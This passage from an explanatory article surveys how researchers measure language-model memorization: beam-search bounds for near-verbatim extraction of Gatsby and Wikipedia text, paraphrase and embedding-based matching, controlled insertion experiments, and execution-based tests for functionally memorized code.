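A tester could instead prompt the model many times and count the acceptable outputs. If the risk p is 0.001, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of at least one acceptable output. Measuring the risk takes far more samples. The standard error of an estimate from M samples is √(p(1 − p)/M), and keeping it below a tenth of p requires M ≈ 100/p, or about 100,000 samples per passage for p = 0.001. Cooper and colleagues use 0.001 as the lowest probability that counts as extraction, and they checked this minimum against text that the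 models had not trained on.

### Decoding-constrained beam search

Most of the trillion variants are absurd. Replacing "the" with "jazz" in a famous sentence is only one edit, but the model would almost never do it. Nearly all of the risk comes from a small number of likely variants, which beam search can find without sampling. Cooper and colleagues modified it to follow the same decoding rule as the user's own sampling, hence the name decoding-constrained beam search. With top-40 sampling, a beam of 20 and a limit of five edits, it works as follows:

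1. Start with the prefix as the only path.
2. For each path, compute the probabilities of the next token, keep the 40 highest and rescale them so that they sum to 1, as top-40 sampling does.
3. Extend each path by each of its 40 tokens, and multiply the path's probability by the new token's probability.
4. Keep the 20 most probable paths and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the paths are 50 tokens longer than the prefix. After the last token, skip step 4, which leaves up to 800 finished continuations.
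6. Keep the continuations within five edits of the true suffix, and add up their probabilities.

The total is a lower bound on the risk, p(z, ε). The search gives the exact probability of each distinct finished continuation under top-40 sampling, and including the continuations it missed could only raise the sum. The search is also deterministic, so running it again gives the same total, whereas an estimate from samples can come out too high or too low.

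A lower bound of zero would also be valid, so the method is useful only if the search keeps the variants that account for most of the risk. It usually does for memorized text. If a 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.001, at most nine of its tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less, because 0.5¹⁰ is below 0.001. Each of the remaining tokens, at least 41 in total, has a probability above 0.5 and must be the model's top choice at that point. The search is therefore likely to keep such a continuation among its leading paths from start to finish.

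A beam search of width 20 is guaranteed to keep any path whose probability stays above 1/21 (about 4.8%) at every step. To push the path out, 20 other paths would have to be at least as probable, and the 21 probabilities would then add up to more than 1.

A variant of the method discards paths during the search once they can no longer finish within a distance of five, which makes room for others that still could. With the Hamming distance, this happens at the sixth mismatch. With the Levenshtein distance, later tokens can repair an earlier misalignment, so the program keeps the current row of the edit-distance table for each path and drops the path when every entry in the row exceeds five. In the researchers' experiments, this variant was faster and generally gave higher bounds, although they also constructed a case in which it gives a lower one.

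The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For one *Gatsby* passage and Llama 2 7B, it gave a bound of about 0.01, or 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. Drawing 20 samples produced no acceptable output.

### The *Gatsby* passage

For the passage with the 0.1431 probability, which came from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 model, Cooper and colleagues compare the exact text with two close variants. One is the greedy continuation, with a probability of 0.1477. The other has a probability of 0.0671. The three together give

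0.1477 + 0.1431 + 0.0671 = 0.3579

so the model produces one of them in more than a third of attempts. Adding all the other continuations that the search found within five edits raises the bound to 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

In three attempts, a user has a 37% chance of getting the exact passage and at least a 97% chance of getting it with at most five edits. The larger figure is surely the relevant one for a publisher worried about copying, since few readers would notice the edits.

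### Results by model size and text type

Cooper and colleagues tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data. The table gives the share that OLMo 2 32B reproduced under four versions of the test.

| | Exact text only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Single greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.001 under top-40 sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing edits and accounting for sampling each more than doubled the greedy exact-match rate, and together they quadrupled it. Rates for 5,000 passages from newer Wikipedia pages stayed close to zero, so the looser test was not simply detecting predictable text. Memorization rates and the gap between greedy decoding and beam search both grew with model size across the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2.

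Model size had a larger effect for *The Great Gatsby* and the Llama 2 models. Cooper and colleagues cut the book into 13,390 overlapping passages and looked for those that became extractable only when they allowed edits. There were 76 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,606 for the 70-billion-parameter model, a 21-fold increase for ten times as many parameters. A larger model reproduced exactly many of the passages that the smaller models could reproduce only with edits.

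Of those 1,606 passages, 1,289 had zero probability of being reproduced exactly under top-40 sampling, because at some point the book's next token was not among the model's top 40 choices. The cause was often trivial. In one passage, the spacing around a dash differed ("money— that" and "money—that"), and the model produced the near-verbatim version with a probability of 0.777. An exact-match test would assign that passage no risk.

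Cooper and colleagues also measured how much of each extractable passage's risk came from the exact text. For Llama 2 7B and *Gatsby*, the median share was 27.5%, and it fell as the models grew. For OLMo 2 7B and Wikipedia, it was 0.03% and rose slightly with size. For the Pythia models and the Enron emails, it rose sharply with size. The training data may contain several editions of *Gatsby* with different spelling and punctuation, which would spread the probability over several versions, but they did not test this explanation. Because the share varies so much across models and texts, no fixed factor converts an exact-match rate into a near-verbatim one.

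### What edit distance misses

Edit distance is very sensitive to token order, so moving text can raise it sharply. Swapping the two halves of a 50-token passage can take 50 edits, as many as replacing the whole passage, even though every token is still there. BLEU handles this case much better, staying at about 0.97, because the swap breaks only the few runs of tokens that cross the point where the halves meet.

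Neither measure accounts for synonyms. The paraphrase of the harbour log that begins "At first light" shares no two-word run with the original, so its BLEU score is zero. Turning the log into this paraphrase, which keeps the facts, takes at least 18 word edits, while turning it into the sentence about the tug, which changes every name and nearly every detail, takes only ten. Raising the limit on edits would not help, because the tug sentence would count as a match before the paraphrase did.

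Small edits can also change what a text says. Replacing "before he sent for a doctor" with "after he sent for a doctor" is a single edit that reverses the order of events. Hayes and colleagues give examples from Pythia 12B and Wikipedia. In one, the greedy output put a Japanese handball player at the 1984 Summer Olympics, when the article had 1988. In another, it placed a Polish village south-west of a nearby town instead of east of it. The token edit distances were 10% and 4%, so a near-verbatim test that allows five edits in 50 tokens would count both outputs as copies. But the wording around the errors is standard for Wikipedia articles of these kinds, and the model got the year and the direction wrong, which are the details specific to each article.

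## Paraphrase and semantic memorization

Counting edits cannot catch the paraphrase of the harbour log, because the paraphrase shares almost no wording with the original. A tester has to compare the information in the two texts instead. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, took three categories from research on plagiarism and illustrated them with sentences about a boy called Jack:

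| Category | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | My name is Jack | My name is Jack |
| Paraphrase | My name is Jack | Jack is my name |
| Idea | A boy tell me in the class that his name is Jack | A boy is Jack |

A paraphrase restates the original sentence by sentence. In idea memorization, the output condenses a longer passage into fewer sentences or expands a short one. In both cases, an output counts as memorized only if it contains information that was in the training text but not in the prompt. The sentences about Jack show how two texts can be related, but they are not evidence of memorization, since any model might call a boy Jack.

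### Measuring it with plagiarism software

Zeng and colleagues studied fine-tuned models, because developers often fine-tune on private data such as exchanges between patients and doctors. Their test works as follows:

1. Take 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data. Prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of each, or 15 tokens if the texts are short, and hold back the rest.
2. Use a search engine to find the ten held-back endings that share the most distinctive words with the output. The output can match the ending of any example, not only its own.
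3. Compare the output with those ten endings, using software from a 2014 plagiarism-detection competition. The software represents each sentence by its words, gives rare words more weight, and looks for similar passages of at least 50 characters.
4. Sort each match into one of the three categories. For paraphrases, a neural classifier called RoBERTa also estimates how likely it is that the two passages really are paraphrases.

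They applied the test to T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters, before and after fine-tuning it for five tasks. The table gives the share of prompts that led to a match.

| Task | Before | After | Verbatim (after) | Paraphrase (after) | Idea (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news | 13.98% | 22.33% | 4.23% | 17.45% | 0.65% |
| Answering patients | 1.60% | 8.27% | 0.02% | 6.84% | 1.41% |
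| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 0.78% | 0.80% | 0.04% | 0.46% | 0.30% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.04% | 0.11% | 0.00% |
| Translating | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Exact copies made up less than a fifth of the matches for the news model and almost none for the medical model. A public summarization model that others had fine-tuned on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles showed the same pattern, with a total match rate of 20.7% and a verbatim match rate of 1.3%.

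The totals are not memorization rates, though. T5-base had a 13.98% match rate on the news articles before it was fine-tuned on them. Zeng and colleagues say it may have seen some of the articles in pretraining. The software may also find matches without any memorization. News articles keep returning to their subject, so a model that only repeats the names in the prompt can write a sentence that resembles the held-back part.

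The increase of 8.35 percentage points is a better estimate, but fine-tuning also teaches a model to write like a news summary. A matched comparison on unseen articles could have separated this effect from memorization. The news dataset includes about 5,600 articles that were not in the fine-tuning data, but the researchers reported match rates only for articles that were. The match rate rose from 14.32% after three passes through the data to 22.33% after five, as expected if the model was memorizing.

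Most of the additional paraphrases are also doubtful. Of the 7.71 points that fine-tuning added in that category, 5.76 come from pairs that RoBERTa scored as more likely not to be paraphrases. The published examples also vary in how convincing they are. In one, the model wrote that Kim Jong Un's murdered half-brother had $100,000 in cash in his backpack, a very specific detail that also appears in a training article. In another, the model wrote about a man convicted of rape and seven counts of indecent assault, and the software matched this to a sentence about someone charged with one count of rape and one of sexual assault. The two sentences may share little more than the standard phrasing of court reports. A third output was counted as a paraphrase although it gave the length of an American footballer's touchdown run as 1 yard instead of the article's 4.

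Zeng and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how much of the input each task needs. A model has to use most of an article's details to summarize it, but can judge sentiment from a few words. They tested this by fine-tuning T5-base twice on the same clothing reviews, and the model trained to summarize the reviews memorized more than the one trained to classify them. Output length may explain part of the difference, because the software requires 50 matching characters and a model trained to answer "Positive" is unlikely to produce that many.

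### Summaries, famous facts and translations

The rule that the information must be missing from the prompt is harder to apply than it looks. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a message from a patient who has felt unwell since the beginning of the month. She gives her age as 20, then her height and weight, and says she is six months pregnant and cannot stop vomiting. The prompt contains the message only up to her age. If the model continues with her height and weight, it has memorized the message. If it writes that a 20-year-old woman has felt bad for a month, the researchers treat the output as a summary of the prompt.

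But the prompt does not say that the patient is a woman. That detail is only in the held-back text, where she mentions the pregnancy, so by a strict reading of the rule, the summary contains held-back information. It is still poor evidence of memorization, because a model that had never seen the message would guess the patient's sex correctly about half the time, while a correct height and weight are much harder to guess.

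The strength of the evidence depends on how unlikely the new details would be without the training text. Suppose that a model that never saw the harbour log would call the ship *Marigold* once in 1,000 attempts, name the captain Owen Pritchard once in 100,000 and have him rescue a cat once in 200. If these choices are independent, all three would appear together once in 20 billion attempts, so the paraphrase of the log is strong evidence of memorization.

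A model is unlikely to guess a famous fact, but it can learn one from many sources. In one paraphrase the software found, the summarization model wrote that doctors had told the Argentine president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, to take a month off work because of a subdural haematoma. No model would guess that, so it must have come from the training data or the prompt. But news outlets around the world reported the diagnosis, so the match does not show that the model learned it from the article the software found. A paraphrase makes the source harder to identify than an exact copy does, because it does not preserve the outlet's wording.

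A translation fits the definition of a paraphrase because it has the same content in different words. The search engine and the plagiarism software both depend on shared words, so they would match only the names in a French version of the harbour log. This may have affected the 0% result for translation models. If a model answered in the other language, the software could not have recognized its output as the ending of the original sentence.

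Recall across languages is also hard to establish, even when a model's output matches a known text. A model that recites *The Great Gatsby* in French may have memorized a published French translation, which would be ordinary verbatim memorization. To show recall across languages, a tester needs a text that appears in the training data in only one language, and unseen texts in the second language as controls. Invented texts, or texts that researchers insert into the training data, meet the first condition.

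### Embedding similarity

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors and unrelated texts get different ones. If each vector is scaled to length 1, the similarity of two texts is the sum of the products of their entries:

similarity(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d

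This equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so identical vectors score 1. For example, the two-entry vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used Google's embedding model gemini-embedding-001 to look for memorized post-training data. Post-training covers the stages after pretraining that turn a model into an assistant. Its data are expensive to produce, and their value does not depend on exact wording. An arithmetic exercise, for example, is just as useful for training if its wrong answer choices change. The researchers had OLMo 2 13B generate a million texts like those in its post-training data, then looked for the closest matches among the 939,000 examples its developers had used for fine-tuning.

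They counted a text as memorized if the similarity was at least 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading pairs at different scores. For comparison, they computed string similarity for 100,000 texts, with the usual cut-off of 0.9. The two measures often disagreed:

| What differs between the output and the training example | Embedding similarity | String similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic question: the wrong answer choices | 0.986 | 0.699 |
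| Loan question: the output lacks the answer choices and the worked solution | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Rounding exercise: some of the instructions and all the numbers | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Puzzle about a girl's height: 54 inches or 55, brother or sister | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The arithmetic question is a convincing case of memorization. Both texts ask for 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 and list the correct answer, 5184, as the last of five choices. In both worked solutions, the exponents have lost their formatting, so 12³ × 6⁴ reads "(12)3 x 64". A model that had solved the problem itself would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

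Embeddings can also find the right source when string matching picks the wrong one. For example, one output asks whether it is nonsensical to say that a man used petrol to put out a fire or that he used water. The closest training example by embedding has the same two sentences with a different question. The closest training example by string similarity asks about putting an elephant on a cupboard.

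Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts memorized data at least tenfold, and call this figure conservative. They published histograms of the scores but no memorization rate for either method. The ratio depends on two cut-offs, one chosen by hand and the other taken from earlier work, so changing either would change it.

### What the missing control means

The tenfold estimate also lacks a control. Barbero and colleagues did not measure how often the model's outputs reach a similarity of 0.95 with comparable examples that it had not trained on. Their only baseline for the embedding scores is a less specific prompt, whose outputs had an average best score of 0.857, against 0.892 for the prompt they used. This comparison shows that the better prompt brings the outputs closer to the post-training data, but not how close they would come without memorization.

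Their examples suggest that false positives are likely. One output consists of simple equations to solve, none of which appear in the matched training example. The two texts share only an unusual layout, yet they score 0.95. Reproducing the layout may well be template memorization, but the model made up the equations, so it would be wrong to count the pair as a memorized exercise. Some pairs that score just below the threshold also show only ordinary resemblance. Two puzzles about sharing a pizza, with different people and different numbers, score 0.94. A question about the number of days in a student project and one about the time a professor needs for grading score 0.85, although they share little beyond the step-by-step format.

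Each output's score is also the highest of 939,000 comparisons, and a larger collection is more likely to contain an exercise that resembles any new one. A fair control would compare the outputs with an equally large set of unseen exercises from the same sources. Testers could also apply the original procedure to the outputs of a model that had not trained on the 939,000 examples. Until someone runs one of these controls, the tenfold figure shows only how much more text the embedding rule flags and can't establish how much more the model has memorized.

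In the same paper, Barbero and colleagues also compared Open-Reasoner-Zero with its base model. Its developers post-trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of training the model to predict a given text. Many of the 142,770 training questions became more probable after this training, and some went from a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The model also generated some questions word for word. The base model serves as a reference model, but the researchers did not check whether unseen mathematics questions became more probable too.

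### Inserting texts at random

Researchers who train their own model can build the control in from the start. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. The researchers inserted book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts, randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed web documents that overlapped with the inserted texts. The insertions changed only 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller training set. For each model, they trained a reference model without the insertions.

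One of their tests uses pairs of sentences that say the same thing in different words. The researchers put one randomly chosen sentence from each pair in the training data, then checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. Because the choice was random, a model with no memory of either sentence would assign the inserted one a higher probability about half the time, even if some sentences are easier to predict than others. The model began to favor the inserted sentences when the training data contained four copies of each.

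Both sentences have the same meaning, so the test measures memory for wording rather than meaning. It shows that a model can retain the wording of a text long before it can recite it. The book and Wikipedia passages gave a similar result. With the eight-billion-parameter model and the smaller training set, Wikipedia passages inserted four times were measurably more probable than unseen ones, but the model began to reproduce them exactly only at 16 copies. The memory can also fade, as a one-billion-parameter model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training no longer showed any memory of them at the end.

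The biographies test whether a model can recall facts when the wording changes. Each describes an invented person with a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and identification number. With 16 copies of a biography in its training data, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied missing details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name.

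Wei and colleagues then trained two more models on reworded biographies. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a new version for each copy, and a program checked that each version kept all the details. When the eight-billion-parameter model had the whole biography as context and had to pick a missing detail from a list, it was 89% accurate, compared with 100% for the model trained on identical copies. But training on rewordings gave higher accuracy when the model got only the name, at least for biographies with many copies. The smaller model trained on rewordings could sometimes pick the details from a list but could not write them out at all.

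The results were different for test questions. A single copy of the questions raised accuracy on three of the standard benchmarks the researchers inserted. But when they inserted only reworded versions of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the models did no better than chance on the original questions. One possible reason for the difference is that the reworded biographies kept details such as "Phoenix, Arizona" word for word, so the models had to memorize only short strings and the name they belonged to. To use a reworded exam question, they would have to recognize the whole question in another form.

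The models also picked up some information that no inserted text stated directly. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs in which crowdworkers played characters with assigned traits. The logs included random usernames but not the character descriptions. Given a description and ten usernames, the best model chose the right username 34% of the time for chats inserted 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. When it had to match a username to one of ten descriptions, it did barely better than chance.

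### Learning facts without reciting the text

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) tracks memorization of facts separately from memorization of wording during training. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent 100 events, write about each in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and write questions about the documents. They kept only the questions GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the documents, so that a correct answer from another model would be unlikely to come from general knowledge. They then trained existing Llama and Gemma models further on a mix of one fictional document for every 19 web texts.

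The models began improving on four-option questions about the events early in training, well before the strongest of them could complete all the documents word for word. Larger models improved more. Training on web text alone did not improve their scores, so the gains came from the invented documents.

The reverse also happened when the researchers trained models only on structured outlines of each event's people, places and facts, rather than on the documents. These models soon predicted the outlines almost perfectly, yet improved least on the questions. There were so few outlines that the models saw each one many times, which may have favoured rote learning. An exact-match test would have found the most memorization in the models that had learned the fewest usable facts.

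In some runs, Kirchenbauer and colleagues left a third of the events out of the training data, but the models improved on questions about those events almost as much as on questions about the events they had trained on. The models may have learned what kind of names and plots GPT-4o tends to invent, and some of the invented events may overlap. The check with GPT-4o does not rule this out, because GPT-4o had to answer without options, and picking the most plausible of four is easier. The researchers conclude that they cannot separate memory for facts from memory for style. Only the small difference between the two groups of events can count as evidence that the models learned particular facts.

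### When developers suppress exact copying

If a model stores facts and wording partly separately, suppressing one may leave the other intact. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* describes a method that looks for the individual tokens at which a model relies on memorized text. For each token x_t of a text, the method compares the model with a reference model that has seen the text less often:

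ω_t = log p_model(x_t | earlier tokens) − log p_ref(x_t | earlier tokens)

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models assign a high probability to "is", so ω is close to zero for that word. Only the model that has memorized the sentence assigns a high probability to the digits, so ω is large for them. Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, the top 10% of tokens accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive difference. The method uses these tokens to find patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany recall. As the model generates text, the method monitors those patterns and adjusts the activity when they become strong.

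The method reduced Pythia-6.9B's rate of exact completions on test sequences from 89.31% to 6.96%. It also raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by about half on ordinary text. But an exact-match rate does not measure how much of the content survives in other words. Outputs under the MemFree filter stayed close to the training text after exact copies had almost disappeared. Similarly, a model steered away from a memorized token could pick another word and continue with the same content.

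### Is this just knowledge?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still object to calling them memorization. People read a text, forget the wording and remember what it said, and nobody accuses them of copying. The argument depends on three claims:

- The model could have learned the same information from many other texts.
- Putting information into new words shows that the model has generalized.
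- Information that a model has generalized is knowledge, and therefore not memorized.

A model could often have learned a fact from other sources. This is true of the Argentine president's illness and of most facts that anyone would ask a model about, so a paraphrase of such a fact is not evidence that the model memorized a particular document. But researchers can check the training data for other sources, and the invented biographies have none. The email address of a person who does not exist appears only in the texts that the researchers inserted, and the reference models were not trained on those texts.

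The results on reworded biographies partly support the claim about generalization. A model that saw the same facts in many wordings could answer new questions about them, which a model that had only stored a string of words could not do. However, it generalized the ways of expressing and requesting the facts. The facts themselves follow no pattern, although a model can guess a person's nationality from their name, and Wei and colleagues found that even the models that had never seen the biographies did so fairly often. A model could not work out the person's birth date from text about other people.

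A piece of information can be both knowledge and memorized, although the third claim treats the two as opposites. A birth date learned from one biography is information about a specific training example, so it counts as memorized however flexibly the model can use it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this "factual memorization" and point out that people usually want it, since a model that has read about cats' eyes should be able to explain why cats see well in the dark. But the same ability lets a model answer a question about a private person's email address, so whether the memorization is welcome depends on the information.

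The objection is valid for counts that include text a capable model would have written anyway. It applies to the 13.98% that the plagiarism software found before fine-tuning, unless T5-base had already trained on those articles. It also applies to any exercise that OLMo 2 could have composed because it had trained on thousands of similar ones, and to the questions about events that the FictionalQA models never read about.

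## Functional memorization in code

Deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing takes a reader or an embedding model, and either can be wrong. Code allows a more precise test because a computer can run it. If two functions return the same output for every input, they do the same job, even if their text differs. Owners of confidential code have reason to worry about more than word-for-word copies, because a competitor can use a rewritten pricing rule or fraud check just as well as the original.

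Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, note that by Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Testers instead run both programs on a limited set of inputs and count how often the results agree, which does not settle every case.

### Four types of code clone

Software engineers call similar pieces of code clones and sort them into four types. *A systematic literature review on source code similarity measurement and clone detection* (Zakeri-Nasrabadi, Parsa and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the usual definitions. The table illustrates them with an invented line of Python that sets the mooring fee at 150 pounds for boats longer than 20 metres and 90 pounds for all others.

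| Type | What may differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | `fee = 150 if length > 20 else 90` |
| I | Spacing and comments | `fee = 150 if length > 20 else 90  # pounds` |
| II | Also names and values | `charge = 150 if metres > 20 else 90` |
| III | Also some of the statements | `charge = 150 if metres > 20 else 90; log(charge)` |
| IV | Everything except the behaviour | `fee = 90 + 60 * (length > 20)` |

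The Type IV line works because Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0. An exact-match test would miss all four clones, including the one that only adds a comment.

Only Type IV is defined by behaviour. A Type II clone can have different numbers, so `fee = 200 if length > 30 else 90` is also a Type II clone of the original, although it computes different fees. The border between Types III and IV is vague because the usual definition of Type III doesn't limit how many statements can change.

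Human labels have proved a poor substitute for running the code. Many researchers have tested clone detectors on BigCloneBench, a collection of Java code. Its builders had people check which pieces of code performed a given task, such as copying a file, and then automatically paired all the pieces that did, even if the task was a minor part of the code. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined 406 pairs labeled as clones despite their dissimilar text. They estimate that 93.9% of such pairs do not have the same main task.

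### A definition with three conditions

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, define functional memorization by comparing a target model, which trained on a function, with a reference model that did not. They give both models the same prompt and count the function as memorized if it meets three conditions:

1. The target model's version behaves like the training function, with a functional similarity of at least 0.8.
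2. The text of the target model's version differs from the training function, with a BLEU score (the measure of shared word runs) below 0.75.
3. The reference model's version does not behave like the training function, so its functional similarity is below 0.8.

The third condition applies the idea of counterfactual memorization to a single pair of models. Functional similarity is the share of inputs on which two functions agree:

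sim(x, y) = (1/N) × Σₖ 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(y, Iₖ)]

Here x is the training function, y is the generated one, and I₁ to I_N are the inputs. Exec covers everything an observer could notice, including the returned value, any error, printed text, changed files and calls to other programs. The bracket is 1 if all of these match for x and y on a given input, and 0 otherwise.

One function in the study's training data calculates sales commissions for three Bulgarian cities, Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. The prompt contained only the function's name and its two inputs, a city and a sales volume. The target model, OLMo-3-32B, wrote a function with the same three cities and sales thresholds. The training function loops through a list of thresholds and rates, while the model's version uses a chain of "if" statements, so the BLEU score was only 0.26. The reference model wrote a function with flat rates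 for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston.

Meeus and colleagues report a functional similarity of 0.8 for the target model and 0 for the reference model. These ten inputs, chosen here for illustration, would give the same scores:

| Input | Training function | Target model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary sales, such as 800 in Varna | The city's rate, which is 7.5% in this case | Same rate | 0% |
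| Sales of 300 in Burgas | Error: unknown city | 0% | 0% |
| Sales of −50 in Varna | Error: negative sales | 4.5% | 0% |

The target model's version agrees on 8 of 10 inputs, which meets the threshold, and the reference model's version agrees on none. The function therefore counts as memorized, although the target model left out the error checks. Requiring agreement on all 10 inputs would have excluded it, even though the model reproduced the commission rates, the part the owner would want to protect.

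### From training file to score

The full procedure works as follows:

1. **Select functions.** Meeus and colleagues took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the target model's later training data. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then picked out those whose logic an owner would want to keep confidential, such as business rules. Its instructions excluded textbook algorithms, coursework and competition solutions, and it kept 7–10% of the functions. The researchers tested 5,000 functions per dataset, except for Rust (2,612) and Go (3,735), which had fewer that qualified.
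2. **Complete them.** They gave the target and reference models the function's signature, which is the line with its name and inputs, along with up to 250 tokens of code leading up to it. They left out the description that programmers often write under the signature, because it would help a model write the function without having seen it. Both models used greedy decoding.
3. **Make the code run.** Most real functions depend on other code, files or websites. An AI coding agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, built stand-ins for whatever was missing.
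4. **Write and run the tests.** The agent designed ten inputs by studying the training function, with instructions not to look at the generated versions first. It then ran all three functions on each input and compared the results.
5. **Check the tests.** A score counted only if the training function ran on at least eight inputs, the inputs exercised at least 80% of its lines, and the results included at least two different outcomes. Otherwise, the researchers marked the function as inconclusive.

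The last step matters because weak tests make different functions look alike. If every input to the commission function named an unknown city, any function that rejected unknown cities with the same error would get a perfect score.

The agents reached a conclusive score for about 90% of functions in most languages and about 80% in Rust. They averaged about two minutes per Python function and between four and five minutes per Rust function. At that speed, 5,000 Python functions take about 200 hours of agent time, but the researchers shortened the wait by running up to 30 agents at once. On one set of Python functions, the agents got conclusive results for 90.2%, compared with 12.8% for a simpler method. In that method, the same model wrote the inputs and any missing code without an agent and had one chance to fix errors.

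Scores also depend somewhat on the agent. When the researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's Codex agent, its scores correlated with Claude Code's at 0.79.

Ten random inputs can miss large differences between programs. If two programs disagree on a share δ of all inputs, m random tests will miss the difference with probability (1 − δ)^m, a formula given in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025). Two programs that disagree on 10% of inputs would therefore match on all ten tests about 35% of the time. The 0.8 threshold is looser, and two programs that disagree on 30% of inputs would reach it about 38% of the time.

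The agents do better than random testing because they aim for inputs that exercise each branch of the function, but small test sets still miss real differences. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six models simplify or speed up existing programs, then compared each rewrite with the original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. The original programs came with an average of between 3 and 21 tests per problem, and about a fifth of the rewrites that behaved differently had passed all of them. A later tool, *DIFUZZI* (2026), automates these large comparisons for Python and Java.

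### What the textual tests missed

Meeus and colleagues tested four target models. For OLMo-3, they used versions from before and after midtraining, a late stage of training on selected data. The reference models for StarCoder and CrystalCoder were also earlier versions of the target models.

| Target model | Languages | Functions memorized functionally |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B | Python, Java, C, Rust, Go | 1.0–3.4% |
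| OLMo-3-7B | Python, Java, C, Rust, Go | 0.7–2.8% |
| StarCoder-15B and CrystalCoder-7B | Python | 0.3–0.5% |

For OLMo-3-32B, the rate was 3.4% in C and Rust and about 1.7% in Java and Go. Meeus and colleagues also measured near-verbatim memorization against the reference models and found rates of 0.3–1.0% across all the models.

The third condition excluded many matches. In C, OLMo-3-32B reproduced the behaviour of 8.1% of the functions with conclusive scores, but the reference model reproduced 6.3%. Without a reference model, a tester would have reported more than twice the final figure of 3.4%.

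The BLEU test missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged for OLMo-3-32B, so an audit that only compares text would miss nearly all the functions that the model had rewritten. Conversely, 66.9% of the functions that the BLEU test flagged did not behave like the training function. Some matched it only in standard phrasing or in the description under the signature.

Others were real copies that failed when run. One training function fetches book ratings from Goodreads using a secret access key written into the code. OLMo-3-32B reproduced it almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 0.88, but replaced the key with a variable name. Its request therefore differed from the original's on every input, and its functional similarity was 0. The 66.9% includes copies like this one, so it is not a false-positive rate for the textual test, and an auditor needs both the textual and functional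 tests.

Audits of newer models still mostly compare text. *E2E-SWE* (2026) measures the share of 12-token sequences in a model's code that also appear in the original project. For three Claude models, that share exceeded half on 24 to 30 of 186 tasks. *ReproBAIT* (2026) looks for matches of at least 25 tokens but acknowledges that it may miss reworked code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports near-verbatim matches. Tests like these would probably miss the commission function.

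### Cheaper substitutes for running the code

Because agents are slow, Meeus and colleagues checked whether faster measures could predict the result of the execution test. They used 4,510 Python functions completed by OLMo-3-32B, of which 89 had reached a functional similarity of 0.8. The best measure was a rating by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, of how closely the logic of the two functions matched. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 1% of the other functions, it caught 68% of the 89. BLEU caught 29%, the four embedding models 27–30%, and measures that compare code structure 27–34%.

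When matches are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can make many of the flags wrong. The judge would correctly flag about 61 functions and wrongly flag about 44, so roughly four in ten flags would be false. These figures apply to only one set of Python functions. On the other sets, Meeus and colleagues used a different judge, Llama 3.3 70B, which detected only 26–41% of matches at the same false-positive rate, even with the best prompt. The judge also replaces only the first condition, so a tester still needs the reference model to tell memorization from ordinary competence.

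Embeddings did badly because they give high scores to functions about the same thing, even when the functions behave differently. For example, one training function builds a web address for Baidu's translation service. On every input, OLMo-3-32B's version behaved like the original and the reference model's version failed. All four embedding models gave the failed version a similarity of 0.97 or 0.98, against 0.99 or 1.00 for the working one. Both would pass the 0.95 cut-off that Barbero and colleagues used for post-training data with a different embedding model.

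### Many versions of the same logic

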